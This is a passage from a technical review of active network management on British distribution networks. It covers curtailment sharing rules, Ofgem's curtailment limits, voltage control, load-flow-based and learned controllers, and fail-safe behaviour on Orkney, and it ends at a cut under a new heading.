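UK Power Networks also had to decide what would happen once the quota was full. It considered making all the generators help pay for the reinforcement, but developers would have faced a liability with no known date, so it made the contribution voluntary. A generator that declined would stay on its existing terms and accept whatever size the next quota turned out to be. The company recognised that this gave generators some incentive to wait for others to pay.

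The quota did not suit every site. For a single wind farm where reinforcement was very expensive or unrealistic, the two costs would be equal only after curtailment had become intolerable, so the company used LIFO there. Western Power Distribution also based its Lincolnshire terms on LIFO, after a workshop with generators.

### What the fairness models add

Andoni and colleagues simulated a year of curtailment to see how much the rule affects each generator. Their three wind farms had capacities of 7, 2 and 3 MW, in order of connection. Local demand was a constant 6 MW, and the network could not export any power. The researchers drew 8,760 hourly wind speeds from a statistical distribution typical of Britain, and varied how closely the wind at the three sites matched.

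With identical wind at all three sites, LIFO reduced the newest generator's annual output by 67.4 per cent. Pro-rata sharing reduced every generator's output by the same percentage, but produced the most curtailment events because every generator had to respond each time. The researchers note that this can require more expensive turbines with finer control. The network was an unusually severe case, with capacity at twice the demand and no export, so the 67.4 per cent indicates how unequal LIFO can become rather than what a typical new generator should expect.

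Fractional Round Robin is a proposed compromise in which generators take turns, and each turn lasts until the generator has given up an amount equal to its rated capacity. If a scheme has to remove 6 MW twice from generators rated at 7, 2 and 3 MW, the first cut comes entirely from the 7 MW generator. The second takes 1 MW more from it, and 2 MW and 3 MW from the others. Over the two events, each generator's loss is exactly proportional to its size. Pro-rata sharing would reach the same totals with six separate instructions to generators, while this rule needs four. The saving depends on a sequence of cuts. A generator may still lose everything in a valuable hour while its neighbours lose nothing.

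The game in the paper's title concerns who builds a new line. In the model, one investor pays for a line and may build a wind farm. Local developers then decide how much of their own capacity to connect, paying the investor a fee for each megawatt-hour they send. The researchers based the model on a link between the Kintyre peninsula and the Scottish mainland, with a peak demand of 150 MW and wind measurements from 1999 to 2015. Both sides could make a profit if the fee was between 15 and 75 per cent of the electricity price, or about £11 to £56 per megawatt-hour at the researchers' assumed price of £74.30.

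Every version of the game used proportional sharing, so the results do not show whether LIFO would have discouraged the local developers. However, the researchers cite their own earlier modelling for the view that fair sharing maximises the capacity built.

"Fair" has several possible meanings here. Matt, Shilov and Bolognani (2026), in *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment*, examined four rules for household solar panels and showed that they are all versions of one formula:

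share = (permitted output − guaranteed minimum) ÷ (best possible output − guaranteed minimum)

The rule gives every generator the same share, and makes that share as large as the network allows. Economists call this the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution. The four rules differ only in their definitions of the guaranteed minimum and the best possible output. The last column below shows the result of each rule when a total of 3 MW must be cut from G1, G2 and G3. The generators use none of their own electricity, except in the second row, where G1 uses 1 MW on site.

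| What the rule equalises | Guaranteed minimum | Best possible output | Cuts to G1, G2 and G3 (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of available generation | Zero | Available generation | 1.33, 1, 0.67 |
| Share of possible export | Own consumption | Available generation | 1.13, 1.13, 0.75 |
| Amount exported | Own consumption | Own consumption plus a fixed entitlement | 2, 1, 0 |
| Amount cut | Available generation minus a fixed amount | Available generation | 1, 1, 1 |

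The first row is ordinary pro-rata sharing. The third limits every generator to 2 MW, and happens to give the reverse of the LIFO cuts. The fourth is not always possible. If the scheme had to remove 7 MW, each generator would have to cut 2.33 MW, but G3 is producing only 2 MW.

Matt and colleagues prefer this formula partly because it does not depend on a kilowatt-hour being worth the same to every household. It also avoids an error of some common inequality measures, which can rank giving two households 1 unit each above giving them 2 and 1, although neither household is better off with 1 each. A household that could generate more after a network upgrade never gets a smaller allowance because of the upgrade.

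The study simulated one day on a small Swiss network with five household sites, recalculating every 15 minutes. A rule that only minimised the total energy lost treated the sites very unequally, depending on their electrical distance from the substation. The study did not test LIFO, and its formula distinguishes owners only by their reference points, so it ignores connection dates. The formula is useful to a DNO mainly because it requires a scheme's designers to state what each generator is entitled to.

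### British limits on curtailment since 2023

Sharing rules divide the risk of curtailment among generators, but until 2023 the DNO carried almost none of it, according to UK Power Networks' *Ofgem Significant Code Review (SCR)*. The terms also varied between DNOs, and curtailment had no standard definition.

Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, changed this for new connections. Its *Decision* (2022) requires the DNO to include a curtailment limit, in hours or as a percentage of time, in each offer of a "curtailable connection". Ofgem chose hours because customers can easily understand them and forecast the energy involved themselves. The operator of a wind farm still has to work out whether those hours are likely to be windy.

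The detailed rules took effect on 1 April 2023, through a change to the agreement that governs connections to distribution networks. Ofgem's *Distribution Connection and Use of System Agreement (DCUSA) DCP404* (2022) describes how a DNO sets the limit. The DNO starts with a year's record of the load on the equipment that needs reinforcement. It adds the capacity of the new connection and of other customers' accepted and pending offers, then adjusts the total for the chance that some of those projects will not go ahead. A "curtailment threshold" of 95 per cent allows for growth in the background load. Some respondents to the consultation called that figure arbitrary, but Ofgem accepted it and asked the industry to monitor how well the limits work.

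If a DNO expects to exceed a customer's limit, it must make reasonable efforts to avoid this, including paying other customers to change their generation or consumption. If it exceeds the limit anyway, it pays the customer a set price for the excess. Ofgem requires that price to be consistent across DNOs, markedly higher than the usual price of flexibility, and high enough to discourage DNOs from exceeding limits. SSEN publishes separate prices for curtailed imports and exports.

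Ofgem originally intended not to cap what a DNO might have to pay for flexibility. Supporters argued that expensive flexibility would push DNOs to forecast better and build new capacity in time. They feared that with a cap, DNOs would treat curtailable customers as "free flexibility". The DNOs replied that an exceptionally windy year could expose them to unlimited costs where few customers could help. To protect themselves, they would have to set curtailment limits so high that developers would reject the offers. Ofgem sided with the DNOs and capped the unit price, but not the amount of excess curtailment they might have to pay for.

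Most offers also need an end date, after which the customer must have its full capacity. The DNO sets the date for each site according to the work already known to be necessary. The arrangement can stay open-ended if the customer never asks for a firm connection or refuses to pay its share of an especially expensive reinforcement.

These protections do not cover households and small businesses, which cannot have curtailable connections because Ofgem regards their supply as an essential service. Connections agreed under the old terms keep those terms unless the customer applies for new ones, so the reform did not alter the queue on Orkney. Interruptions caused by faults do not count towards the limit because other standards cover them.

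The exclusion with the most money at stake is curtailment caused by the transmission grid. Ofgem excluded it because DNOs do not control that grid. Generators objected that a lost megawatt-hour costs them the same whichever network is full. The exclusion matters more as DNOs connect projects before transmission upgrades are ready. According to SSEN's *Technical Limits Curtailment Methodology*, most of the points where its networks meet the transmission grid are constrained and awaiting significant reinforcement. National Grid and UK Power Networks have consulted on what information to give customers about curtailment caused by the distribution and transmission networks.

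### Estimates and the queue behind them

A developer may now receive both a contractual limit on curtailment in hours and an estimate of curtailment in megawatt-hours. National Grid's *Curtailment Estimator Guidance* (2026) explains how the company's distribution business produces the estimate. The method applies LIFO separately at each constraint, so a generator does not lose output to a constraint that it barely affects.

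The calculation goes through the year in half-hour steps. It starts with historic flows on each line and transformer, then adds the expected output of the projects in the queue, weighted by how strongly each one affects that equipment. Where the total exceeds a limit, the method deals with overloads at the lowest voltage first, starting with the worst at each level. It cuts the newest project that contributes at least 2 per cent to the flow there, then works back through the queue. It then recalculates the flows and repeats the process, leaving transmission limits until last. Starting at the lowest voltage reduces total curtailment, since a cut that relieves a local line often also relieves the larger lines above it.

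In a worked example, a 16.8 MW site at Chesterfield is eighth in the queue. Curtailment would reduce its potential annual output from 147,563 MWh to 123,075 MWh, a loss of 16.6 per cent. The uncurtailed figure assumes full output in every half-hour, so the example shows how to read a report but is of little use for estimating a real wind farm's lost hours, which would depend on the weather.

The estimate assumes that all lines and transformers are in service, and it leaves out curtailment by systems other than ANM. Relieving one constraint may also reveal another. For example, if a developer paid to reinforce an overloaded 33,000-volt line, a limit at 132,000 volts might then cause some of the same curtailment.

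National Grid does not guarantee the estimate, but it is liable for curtailment beyond the contractual limit. The limit applies only to the worst single constraint that the site affects, whereas the estimate covers all of them, including those on the transmission grid. A customer's total curtailment could therefore be much higher than the limit without the customer receiving compensation.

Customers whose connections do not qualify for a limit receive only an estimate, according to National Grid's *Curtailment Analysis*, but the company publishes the input data so that they can check the estimate. UK Power Networks publishes a record of curtailment events at individual sites, which lets developers compare forecasts with what happened.

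### Trading a place in the queue

A fixed queue does not reflect what a megawatt-hour is worth to each customer at the time. Suppose G3 would lose £75 for each megawatt-hour curtailed, and a factory behind the same constraint could raise its consumption at a cost of £40 per megawatt-hour. If G3 pays the factory £55 per megawatt-hour to do so, both are better off. The flow through the constraint falls by as much as if G3 had been curtailed, provided G3 and the factory have an equal effect on it.

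BiTraDER, a project run by SP Electricity North West, the DNO for north-west England, tests trades of this kind. As Electricity North West defines the trade, a buyer on an ANM connection pays another customer to take over its curtailment obligation, and in return gets a better position in the list that the ANM system follows. The sellers have connections that the DNO does not normally curtail, and they offer to change their generation or consumption. Trading closes before the scheme acts, so the software has a settled order to apply in real time.

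Greenfield (2026), in *BiTraDER Deliverable 6 Network Trials Report*, describes an early round of simulated trading. The ANM test system sent forecasts of constraints and lists of ten invented generators and consumers to a trading platform, where participants made bids and offers. The platform and its market rules worked, but only seven businesses took part, and some found the timetable too demanding. Project staff had to make some of the trades themselves. Most prices stayed close to the organisers' guide prices, so they are weak evidence of what customers would really pay.

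SP Electricity North West nevertheless forecasts that the project will bring benefits of £681.9 million across Great Britain by 2050, a figure it raised from £581.4 million after a review. Evidence from seven businesses trading invented assets cannot support a national forecast. Greenfield concluded that realistic behaviour would require real assets and money. The company announced the start of live trials in *Groundbreaking project which will test smart energy trading* (2025). Its own IT team ran the ANM system, while a separate company, Electron, ran the market.

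## Voltage limits, network models and learned controllers

The Orkney rule treats a one-megawatt cut at a wind farm as roughly one megawatt of relief at the overloaded cable. This is accurate enough on a line with one route to the grid, but not on networks with loops. The rule also doesn't work for voltage, which depends on the generator's position along the line and on reactive power, a quantity the rule ignores. Managing voltage or a looped network requires a model of the network, and errors in that model cause errors in curtailment.

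### How exports raise voltage

A generator at the far end of an 11 kV line exports real power P, which runs motors and heaters. It may also export or absorb reactive power Q, which flows back and forth between the network and the magnetic fields of its equipment. Reactive power does no useful work, but the line still has to carry its current. The line has a resistance R and a reactance X, which is the extra opposition alternating current meets because of the magnetic field around the conductors.

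The voltage at the generator differs from the voltage at the substation by the current multiplied by the line's impedance, R + jX, where j marks the component a quarter of a cycle out of step. If V is the voltage at the generator, the current is (P − jQ)/V, and multiplying out gives

voltage difference = (RP + XQ)/V + j(XP − RQ)/V

The second term is at right angles to V and hardly alters its size, so engineers usually drop it:

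voltage rise ≈ (RP + XQ)/V

Suppose R and X are both 2 ohms, and the generator exports 3 MW and no reactive power. The voltage rise is 2 × 3,000,000 ÷ 11,000 = 545 V, or 5.0 per cent. If the generator absorbs 1 Mvar of reactive power, Q is negative, and the rise falls to (6,000,000 − 2,000,000) ÷ 11,000 = 364 V, or 3.3 per cent.

For supplies above household voltage but below 132 kV, *The Electricity Safety, Quality and Continuity Regulations 2002* allow a variation of 6 per cent either way, so an 11 kV supply may reach 11.66 kV. If the substation is already running 2 per cent high, the generator's terminals reach 7.0 per cent in the first case, which is illegal, and 5.3 per cent in the second, which isn't. (Keeping the term at right angles gives 6.5 and 5.0 per cent. The approximation overstates the rise a little, but the verdicts stand.)

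### The planner's limit is tighter than the legal one

Planners rarely let the voltage on an 11 kV line come close to 6 per cent above nominal. *Distributed generation on 11kV voltage constrained feeders* (Gill, Plecas and Kockar, 2014) studied a line from a substation in St Andrews for SP Energy Networks, the local distribution network operator. The company allowed no more than 11.25 kV, or 2.3 per cent above nominal, where a generator connects. Its planners assumed 11.2 kV at the substation, minimum demand and full output from the generator.

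That leaves 50 V for the voltage rise. On the 2-ohm line above, with no demand, this allows about 0.28 MW of generation.

The company was this strict because it had hardly any voltage measurements below the substation, and the small transformers that supply homes could do little to correct a high voltage. The limit at 11 kV therefore had to protect customers whose voltage nobody was monitoring. But the voltage measured at the substation ranged from about 10.9 to 11.3 kV, and at times it was over the limit before any generator had raised it. At most points on the line, the amount of generation the network could accept depended more on the substation's voltage than on customers' demand.

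Raising the limit by 50 V, to 11.3 kV, allowed about 200 kW more generation at the far end of the line and about 1 MW more in the middle. The figures come from three months of data, so they are only a first estimate.

Household voltage has its own limits, 216.2 and 253 V, and problems have since appeared at this level. According to an interim report to Ofgem by the IET, the professional body for electrical engineers, up to 5 per cent of low-voltage customers have sustained voltages above 253 V, and the share is rising. Solar inverters and car chargers switch themselves off when the voltage is this high.

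*Modernising Statutory Voltage Limits* (Dunk and Callum, 2025) sets out the network companies' plan to reduce the lower limit to 207 V and keep the upper limit at 253 V. DNOs would use the wider range from 2028 if the government changes the law. They could then run their substations at a lower voltage, which would leave more room for generators to raise it. The proposal covers low voltage only, so the 6 per cent limit in the example would not change.

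### Reactive power first, curtailment last

The formula includes every quantity a scheme can change to correct the voltage: Q, P and the voltage at the substation. The table applies each change to the line described above, with the substation voltage starting 2 per cent high.

| Response | Substation voltage | Real power exported (MW) | Reactive power absorbed (Mvar) | Rise along the line | Voltage at the generator |
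|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +2% | 3 | 0 | 5.0% | +7.0% |
| Absorb reactive power | +2% | 3 | 1 | 3.3% | +5.3% |
| Lower the substation voltage | +0.5% | 3 | 0 | 5.0% | +5.5% |
| Curtail | +2% | 2.4 | 0 | 4.0% | +6.0% |

Only the measure in the last row reduces the generator's electricity sales, which is why engineers use it last. Currie cites work by Zhou and Bialek in which generators are curtailed only after reactive power, voltage regulators and transformer settings have been exhausted. *ANOCA* (Badmus and Pandey, 2024), a method for limiting exports from household solar panels, also adjusts transformers before curtailing those exports.

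*Maximising the benefit of distributed wind generation through intertemporal Active Network Management* (Gill, 2014) describes a simulated 3 MW wind farm that lost 2,500 MWh a year to voltage limits when curtailment was the only remedy, but only 90 MWh when the substation transformer responded to voltages measured elsewhere on the network. Gill also reviews a simulation of a network without curtailment. It could take 29.6 MW of wind farms at the best fixed ratio of real to reactive power, and 39.4 MW when the wind farms could vary that ratio and were co-ordinated with the transformers.

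However, absorbing reactive power increases the current in the line. At 3 MW and 1 Mvar the line carries about 5 per cent more current than at 3 MW alone, and heating losses rise by about 11 per cent. If the line is also close to its thermal limit, correcting the voltage this way can overload it. The amount of reactive power a generator can absorb is also limited. Currie gives the typical range of modern wind turbines as a power factor of 0.95 in either direction, and 1 Mvar at 3 MW is roughly at that limit.

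How much the voltage falls when a generator absorbs reactive power also depends on the line's reactance, X. With X equal to the resistance, R, absorbing a megavar lowers the voltage as much as cutting a megawatt. If X were only 1 ohm, the generator would have to absorb twice as much reactive power for the same effect.

### Sharing the job with tap changers

A substation transformer usually has a tap changer, a switch that alters the ratio between the transformer's windings in small steps while it is carrying power. An automatic control measures the voltage on the outgoing side and moves the tap to keep that voltage near a target. Some controls also raise the target when the current is high, to offset the voltage lost along a heavily loaded line.

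This arrangement is designed for power flowing outwards from the substation. When a generator supplies part of the local demand, less current passes through the transformer, and a control of the second type lowers the voltage as if demand had fallen. This affects every line from that substation, including lines with high demand and no generator.

Suppose one such line loses 8 per cent of its voltage by the far end. If the substation voltage is 2 per cent above nominal, the last customer is at −6 per cent, which is the legal limit. The remedy in the third row of the table cannot be used here, because lowering the tap to help the generator would put that customer below the limit.

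Two controllers can also counteract each other. When a wind farm absorbs reactive power, the flow through the transformer lowers the voltage there, and the tap changer may respond by raising it again. Currie notes that reactive control can also leave the tap in a position that is suitable only while the generator is running. If the generator then trips, customers get the wrong voltage until the tap moves back.

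One solution is to fit a separate voltage regulator on the line between the generator and the substation, so that the tap changer can regulate the voltage for other customers. Currie mentions one on a rural 11 kV network in north Wales. Another solution is to control the tap changer using measurements from the network beyond the substation, as in the simulation where curtailment fell to 90 MWh.

Orkney's ANM scheme needed neither to start operating. According to Currie, the DNO had installed several shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, and a dynamic compensator, which adjusts its reactive power as conditions change. Together they handled slow and fast voltage changes across the whole network without curtailing any generators. The central controller could therefore be used mainly to keep the cables within their thermal limits. Gill found in 2014 that thermal limits were still the ones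 restricting generation on the islands.

Other networks had no such equipment. Gill, Plecas and Kockar wrote in the same year that British ANM schemes had not yet dealt with voltage limits.

### When a megawatt cut is less than a megawatt of relief

The Orkney rule does not hold for voltage, even on a single line. One megawatt of extra demand at the generator's end of the 2-ohm line lowers the voltage there by 182 V. The same demand halfway along lowers the generator's voltage by only 91 V, because it changes the flow through only half the resistance between the substation and the generator. Similarly, in the St Andrews study's model, a kilowatt of extra demand at or beyond the generator's site made room for about a kilowatt of generation, while demand closer to the substation made room for less.

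Power flows behave the same way on a network with loops. Suppose three identical lines connect wind farm A to the grid, wind farm B to the grid, and A to B. Power from A divides between its two routes in inverse proportion to their impedance, so two-thirds goes directly to the grid and one-third goes through B. Power from B divides in the same proportions.

If A produces 12 MW and B produces 9 MW, A's line to the grid carries

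12 × 2/3 + 9 × 1/3 = 11 MW

If that line can carry 10 MW, it is overloaded by 1 MW. If B is the newer wind farm, the Orkney rule would cut its output by 1 MW under "last in, first off". That takes only 0.33 MW off the line. The scheme would measure again, find the line still overloaded and cut again, removing a third of the remaining excess each time. It would eventually clear the overload, but each round has to wait for a wind farm to respond, which took over a minute in the 2006 trial.

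The fractions 2/3 and 1/3 are sensitivity factors. An engineer finds them by running a load flow, which calculates the voltages and flows throughout a network from all production and consumption. The engineer then raises one generator's output by 1 MW, runs the load flow again and records the change in flow on each line. With these factors, the scheme can immediately calculate that it needs to cut B by 3 MW or A by 1.5 MW.

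The factors also show the side effects of curtailment. The line between A and B carries a third of the difference between the two outputs, so cutting B by 3 MW raises the flow on that line from 1 MW to 2 MW. If the line were rated at only 1.5 MW, the cut would overload it, and a scheme whose only meter is on A's line to the grid would not detect the overload.

A set of factors is valid for only one network layout. When B's line to the grid is open for maintenance, all the power from both wind farms flows through A's line, so both factors become 1. Voltage factors also change with demand and output, even when the layout stays the same.

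### What happens if a line fails next

A loop lets a DNO keep supplying customers when it loses a line, but the surviving lines have to be able to carry the load. Contingency analysis tests this in advance. The software removes one line from the model, repeats the load flow, puts the line back and goes on to the next. For the network above, with A at 12 MW and B at 9 MW, the results are:

| Line out of service | A to grid (MW) | B to grid (MW) | Between A and B (MW) |
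|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| A to B | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| B to grid | 21 | 0 | 9 |
| A to grid | 0 | 21 | 12 |

The last two rows are the alarming ones. Suppose each line can carry 12 MW for a short time after a fault. A meter on A's line reads 11 MW, but that reading doesn't show that the flow will jump to 21 MW if B's line fails.

A DNO can either wait for the fault and then cut output very quickly, as Orkney's global trip does, or hold the two wind farms to a total of 12 MW at all times, so that no single fault causes an overload. In this example, the generators lose 1.5 or 3 MW if the DNO waits, and 9 MW day after day if it limits them in advance, even though a fault may not happen for years. Currie describes a scheme in Thrace, in northern Greece, that limited wind farms in advance. Cutting output after a fault would have needed new rules there.

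### Estimating what nobody measures

A load flow calculation requires the output of every generator and the demand of every customer, but DNOs measure only some of these. State estimation fills the gaps by finding the voltages and flows that best fit the available readings while obeying electrical laws. Where there is no meter, it uses an estimate, such as the typical demand of 200 homes on a winter evening, and gives it less weight than a reading.

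State estimation can also detect a faulty meter. In the two-wind-farm network, suppose the readings are 12 MW at A, 9 MW at B, 11 MW on A's line to the grid and 12 MW on B's. The first three readings imply 10 MW on B's line, which conflicts with the fourth. If all four get equal weight, the best fit (the one with the smallest sum of squared errors) puts A at 12.2 MW and B at 9.8 MW. The errors are then 0.2, 0.8, 0.4 and 1.4 MW, and the largest belongs to the meter on B's line. Without that reading, the other three agree exactly. A scheme that used the faulty reading would have cut generation to remove a 2 MW overload that did not exist.

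This depends on an accurate network model, because the estimator checks the meter readings against it. In the St Andrews study, Gill, Plecas and Kockar compared the DNO's model of one line with its map records and found wrong cable lengths and types, including aluminium cable modelled as copper. The model also left out the transformers that supply customers. Meters at the smaller substations did not account for a significant part of the power leaving the main one. After the team corrected the cable data and added standard transformers to the model, the calculated voltages still disagreed with the measured ones, and they had not found out why.

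Those errors were in a planning model, and planners can allow for them with a wide safety margin. A scheme that uses the same model to curtail generators in real time also needs a margin, which reduces the generators' output.

### Optimal power flow

Sensitivity factors show what each cut would do. Optimal power flow chooses among the cuts. The designer specifies what the software may adjust (outputs, reactive power, taps), which limits it must respect, and a quantity to make as small as possible, often the total curtailment. For the overload of 1 MW, the software has to satisfy

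2/3 × cut to A + 1/3 × cut to B ≥ 1

The smallest total is 1.5 MW, all from A. But B is the newer wind farm, and its connection agreement requires it to be cut first. Dolan and colleagues, whose work Currie reviews, give each generator an artificial running cost that is higher the later it connected. The newest generator then looks the most expensive, so the software curtails it first. B must give up twice as many megawatts as A for the same relief, so the software will choose B only if losing a megawatt from A counts as more than twice as bad as losing one from B. With a ratio of 1.5, the optimal solution would be to cut A, which would break the agreement.

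A poorly chosen objective can also make the software waste energy when the network has batteries. Gill, Ault and Kockar warn that if the only objective is to use as much wind energy as possible, the software will charge and discharge an inefficient battery needlessly, because the energy lost in the battery counts as used.

Many methods also trade accuracy for speed. The full equations of an alternating-current network are hard to solve, so these methods use simpler ones. Badmus and Pandey argue that the simpler equations are least accurate when the network is close to its limits, which is when a scheme has to curtail. Their method keeps the full equations. Each household's energy system proposes an export for the next 5 or 15 minutes, and the DNO's software accepts it or sends back a lower figure. They tested the method in simulation on a looped network with 1,420 nodes (counting each of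 the three phases separately).

They also tried three objectives. Minimising the total cut took a lot from a few households. Minimising the sum of squares spread the cuts more widely. Minimising the largest cut to any one household was the most equal, but it curtailed roughly 20 times as much energy as the other two. This difference would not show up on a single line, where everybody's cut has a similar effect.

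### What one DNO requires

National Grid Electricity Distribution, formerly Western Power Distribution, specifies how much of this machinery a scheme needs. Its standard ST:SD11B, *Requirements for Category B Load Management Schemes that utilise Full Pre-event Curtailment* (Hood, 2023), covers ANM schemes that curtail customers before a fault, as in the 12 MW case above.

The scheme reads currents, voltages, power flows and switch positions, and it may use forecasts of weather and demand. From these it calculates the curtailment needed in three situations: the network as it is now, after any single fault it must withstand, and after a plausible change in generation or demand. It must apply enough curtailment for all three within five minutes of a change. It then checks the result and curtails further if the first cut was too small.

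Five minutes is slow compared with Orkney, but a scheme that already leaves headroom for the next fault does not have to react quickly when that fault happens.

For the calculation itself, the standard gives designers a choice. They can run load flows in real time, or on simpler networks they can use values and formulas prepared in advance for each arrangement of the switches. For the two wind farms, the prepared version might be no more than this:

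| Switch positions | Rule |
|---|---|
| All lines in service | A + B must not exceed 12 MW |
| B's line to the grid open | A + B must not exceed 10 MW |

An engineer has run the load flows beforehand, so the controller only has to look up the row, as with the tables in Currie's design. The lookup does not work for a switch position that nobody prepared for. In that case, or if a real-time load flow fails to find a solution, the scheme assumes the worst sensitivity factors and the lowest limits, raises an alarm, and after a delay moves to preset safe outputs.

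The 2023 edition relaxed the requirements for state estimation and contingency calculations on less complex networks. Although the company had many reasons to automate by then, it decided that some schemes did not need the more advanced tools.

The standard covers voltage as well as power flows. The panel at a customer's site can send upper and lower limits for both real and reactive power, so a scheme can use reactive power before it curtails generation. Hood also restricts how far a DNO may rely on the software by requiring voltages below 132 kV to stay within 10 per cent of nominal when the scheme is switched off and the network is intact.

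With the substation 2 per cent high, that would permit a rise of 8 per cent on the 2-ohm line, or 4.84 MW of generation. Without a scheme, the 6 per cent limit permits 2.42 MW. On voltage grounds alone, even the best ANM controller could at most double the generation this line can accept.

### Controllers that learn

All the methods so far follow instructions that an engineer wrote. A learned controller develops its own through training. In reinforcement learning, the usual method, the controller tries actions in a simulator, receives a score for each result, and gradually learns to choose actions that lead to higher scores.

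The case for learned controllers is strongest when a decision now affects what is possible later. Curtailing a wind farm at noon does not limit the options at one o'clock, but running a group of heat pumps at noon does, because they will need less electricity afterwards. If the wind is stronger at one o'clock, the scheme will have used up its flexible demand too early.

Gemine and colleagues put this into a standard mathematical form, a Markov decision process. It has four main parts:

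- The state records what every device is doing, which instructions are still running, and recent wind, sunshine and demand.
- The action sets a maximum output for each generator in the next period and chooses which flexible customers to call on.
- The transition function gives the next state, which depends partly on chance.
- The reward scores the result.

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. The aim is to find one with a high total reward over time, and any method can be used to find it. Gemine and colleagues used existing solvers rather than learning. They wrote the problem as an optimisation over a set of possible futures, in an exact version and two simplified ones. They also published simulators of networks with 5, 33 and 77 nodes so that other researchers could compare methods on the same problem. Ernst, one of Gemine's two colleagues, later worked with Robin Henry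 on Gym-ANM, an open-source package for training standard reinforcement-learning programs on simulated networks of this type. Its introductory network has six nodes.

A good score on such a network is weak evidence that a controller could run a real one. The score combines curtailment and broken limits, so a controller can do well on average while occasionally overloading a cable. A controller that broke a limit in one of every thousand quarter-hours would do so about 35 times a year. A useful result therefore needs a separate count of violations and a comparison with a method that a DNO might really use, such as optimal power flow with the same forecasts, rather than only with a controller that does nothing.

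The other difficulty is that a learned controller also learns any errors in its simulator. The St Andrews model, for example, specified the wrong metal for its cables. The same mistake would affect optimal power flow, but an engineer who found it could correct the model and rerun the calculation, whereas a learned controller might need retraining.

Forecast errors cause trouble for both model-based and learned controllers. Gill, Ault and Kockar used optimal power flow to plan a day of battery charging, heating and wind generation on a simplified version of Shetland's network, in 96 steps of 15 minutes. They advised against applying the schedule directly because it assumed a perfect forecast. Wind farms shut down in very high winds, so a forecast error of 2 metres per second near the shutdown speed can lead to a prediction of full output when there is none, or the reverse.

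One way to limit the damage a learned controller can do is to check its proposed set points with a load flow before sending them. Badmus and Pandey's method already has this structure, with households' software proposing and the DNO's software checking. The controller could still propose wasteful set points, but the check would block unsafe ones as long as the model it used was sound.

None of the working schemes described so far uses a learned controller to curtail generators. Orkney began with direct measurement and a queue, and ST:SD11B provides for load flows or prepared formulas. The standard also allows forecasts as an input, so a learned forecast could be used without giving the model control of any generator's output. These examples cover only two DNOs, and a learned controller may well have been trialled on a live network elsewhere.

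### Was Currie right to leave out AI?

In 2010, Currie argued for simple schemes because DNOs would adopt them sooner and because they would lead to more advanced ones. He cited a register of ANM projects from 2006, in which about 65 per cent were still pure research and 14 per cent were in full use. All the power flow control schemes he found in operation used direct measurement.

He used "artificial intelligence" more broadly than people usually do now. He included constraint programming, which searches systematically through permitted combinations of outputs and involves no learning. His survey also covered a fuzzy-logic controller for a generator's reactive power and an American project that used a neural network to manage household generators, though he could not tell how well the network's training had worked.

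The first half of his prediction was right. Orkney's simple scheme went into service, and 13 years after his thesis a large DNO was still writing prepared formulas into its standard. The second half was only partly right. Load flow, state estimation and contingency analysis are now accepted tools for curtailing generators, and they go well beyond direct measurement. But they are calculations from a model that engineers can inspect, and learning is not used in either of the two places examined here.

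That makes the simple schemes easier to adopt, not better. Five years after Orkney started, British ANM still did not manage voltage. Researchers who tried to extend it to one 11 kV line were held up by the poor state of the DNO's records well before they needed a more sophisticated algorithm.

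## What the scheme does when something fails

An ANM scheme's radio links can drop out, its meters can stick, wind farms can fail to follow instructions, and the central computer can stop. A generator in the scheme may use only the spare network capacity that has just been measured, so the designers have to decide what it may do when a measurement or an instruction fails to arrive; on Orkney, it must stop exporting.

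When a wind farm loses contact with the scheme, its equipment cuts output to zero. Engineers call this kind of preset response a fail-safe action. The setting is harsh, but on a windy night with minimum demand, the older generators can use all of the cables' capacity. The wind farm's equipment cannot determine whether this is happening without contact, so no output above zero is safe in every case.

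### A generator out of contact

The central controller cannot turn down a generator that it cannot reach, so Currie gave that job to the local controller at the generator's site. The local controller counts the messages arriving from the centre. If fewer than a set number arrive in, for example, 60 seconds, it lowers the generator's set point to zero and enforces it in the usual way. The central controller also counts messages, but it can only raise an alarm when it loses contact with a generator.

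The minimum count determines how quickly the local controller reacts. Suppose the central controller sends a message every two seconds, and the local controller keeps a rolling count of those received in the last minute, normally 30. It detects complete silence after about 22 seconds if the minimum is 20, and after about 52 seconds if the minimum is 5. But a minimum of 20 also shuts down a generator on a poor link that loses 40 per cent of messages, even though the 18 a minute that still get through are plenty to control a wind farm.

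Until the local controller acts, the generator stays at its last set point. The cables are still fairly safe, because the central controller can read the flow in them and turn down other generators. But if the newest generator is out of contact when the flow rises, the next one in the queue has to reduce its output instead, so the cost may fall on the wrong owner.

Currie describes no special restart for this case. Once messages get through again, the central controller presumably releases capacity as usual, after the flow has stayed below the reset level for a while. A wind farm could therefore stay at zero output for some time after its radio link recovers.

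Orkney's scheme still works like this. On the scheme's public status page, dated October 2025, SSEN lists three faults that lead to full curtailment of the affected generator: lost communications, a loss of power at the site, and a software failure in the site's ANM panel. SSEN accepts responsibility for the panel software but not for communications to the generators' sites. It uses the same fail-safe action on the Isle of Wight, but its page for that scheme is less clear about who must fix a communications fault, which matters to an owner losing income. SSEN accepts responsibility for the communications there, then adds that the generator must resolve the problem.

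### A lost or false measurement

If a measurement unit stops reporting, the central controller can still reach the generators but has no reading for the constraint point. It detects the loss with the same count of messages. In Currie's design, the controller then sends a set point of zero to every ANM generator whose output can overload that point.

How many generators this affects depends on where the unit is. On an outer island, it may be a single turbine. The scheme uses the readings from the mainland cables to control every ANM generator on Orkney. In January 2013 there were 15, with a total capacity of 18.54 MW, according to MacLeman. Currie suggested that the scheme might sometimes infer a missing flow from other readings. If 20 MW arrives at a junction and 8 MW leaves by one of two lines, the other line must be carrying 12 MW. This works only if every other connection at the junction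 is metered, including the supply to local customers.

False readings are harder to detect, because the messages containing them arrive on time. If a meter on the cables sticks at 38 MW, the scheme cuts 3 MW to bring the flow down to 35 MW, measures again, still gets 38 MW and cuts another 3 MW. Seven rounds of this would shut down all 18.54 MW of generation, which would keep the cables safe but lose the owners money.

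A meter stuck at 30 MW is more dangerous. The scheme would never trim the generators' output, and its sequential and global trips would not operate either, because they rely on the same reading. Only equipment with its own measurements, such as the circuit protection, could then stop the generators from overheating a cable.

Comparing readings can expose some of these faults. Two similar cables that share a load should carry similar flows, and state estimation extends the comparison to a whole network. Neither method helps at an isolated point with one meter.

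### A generator that exceeds its set point

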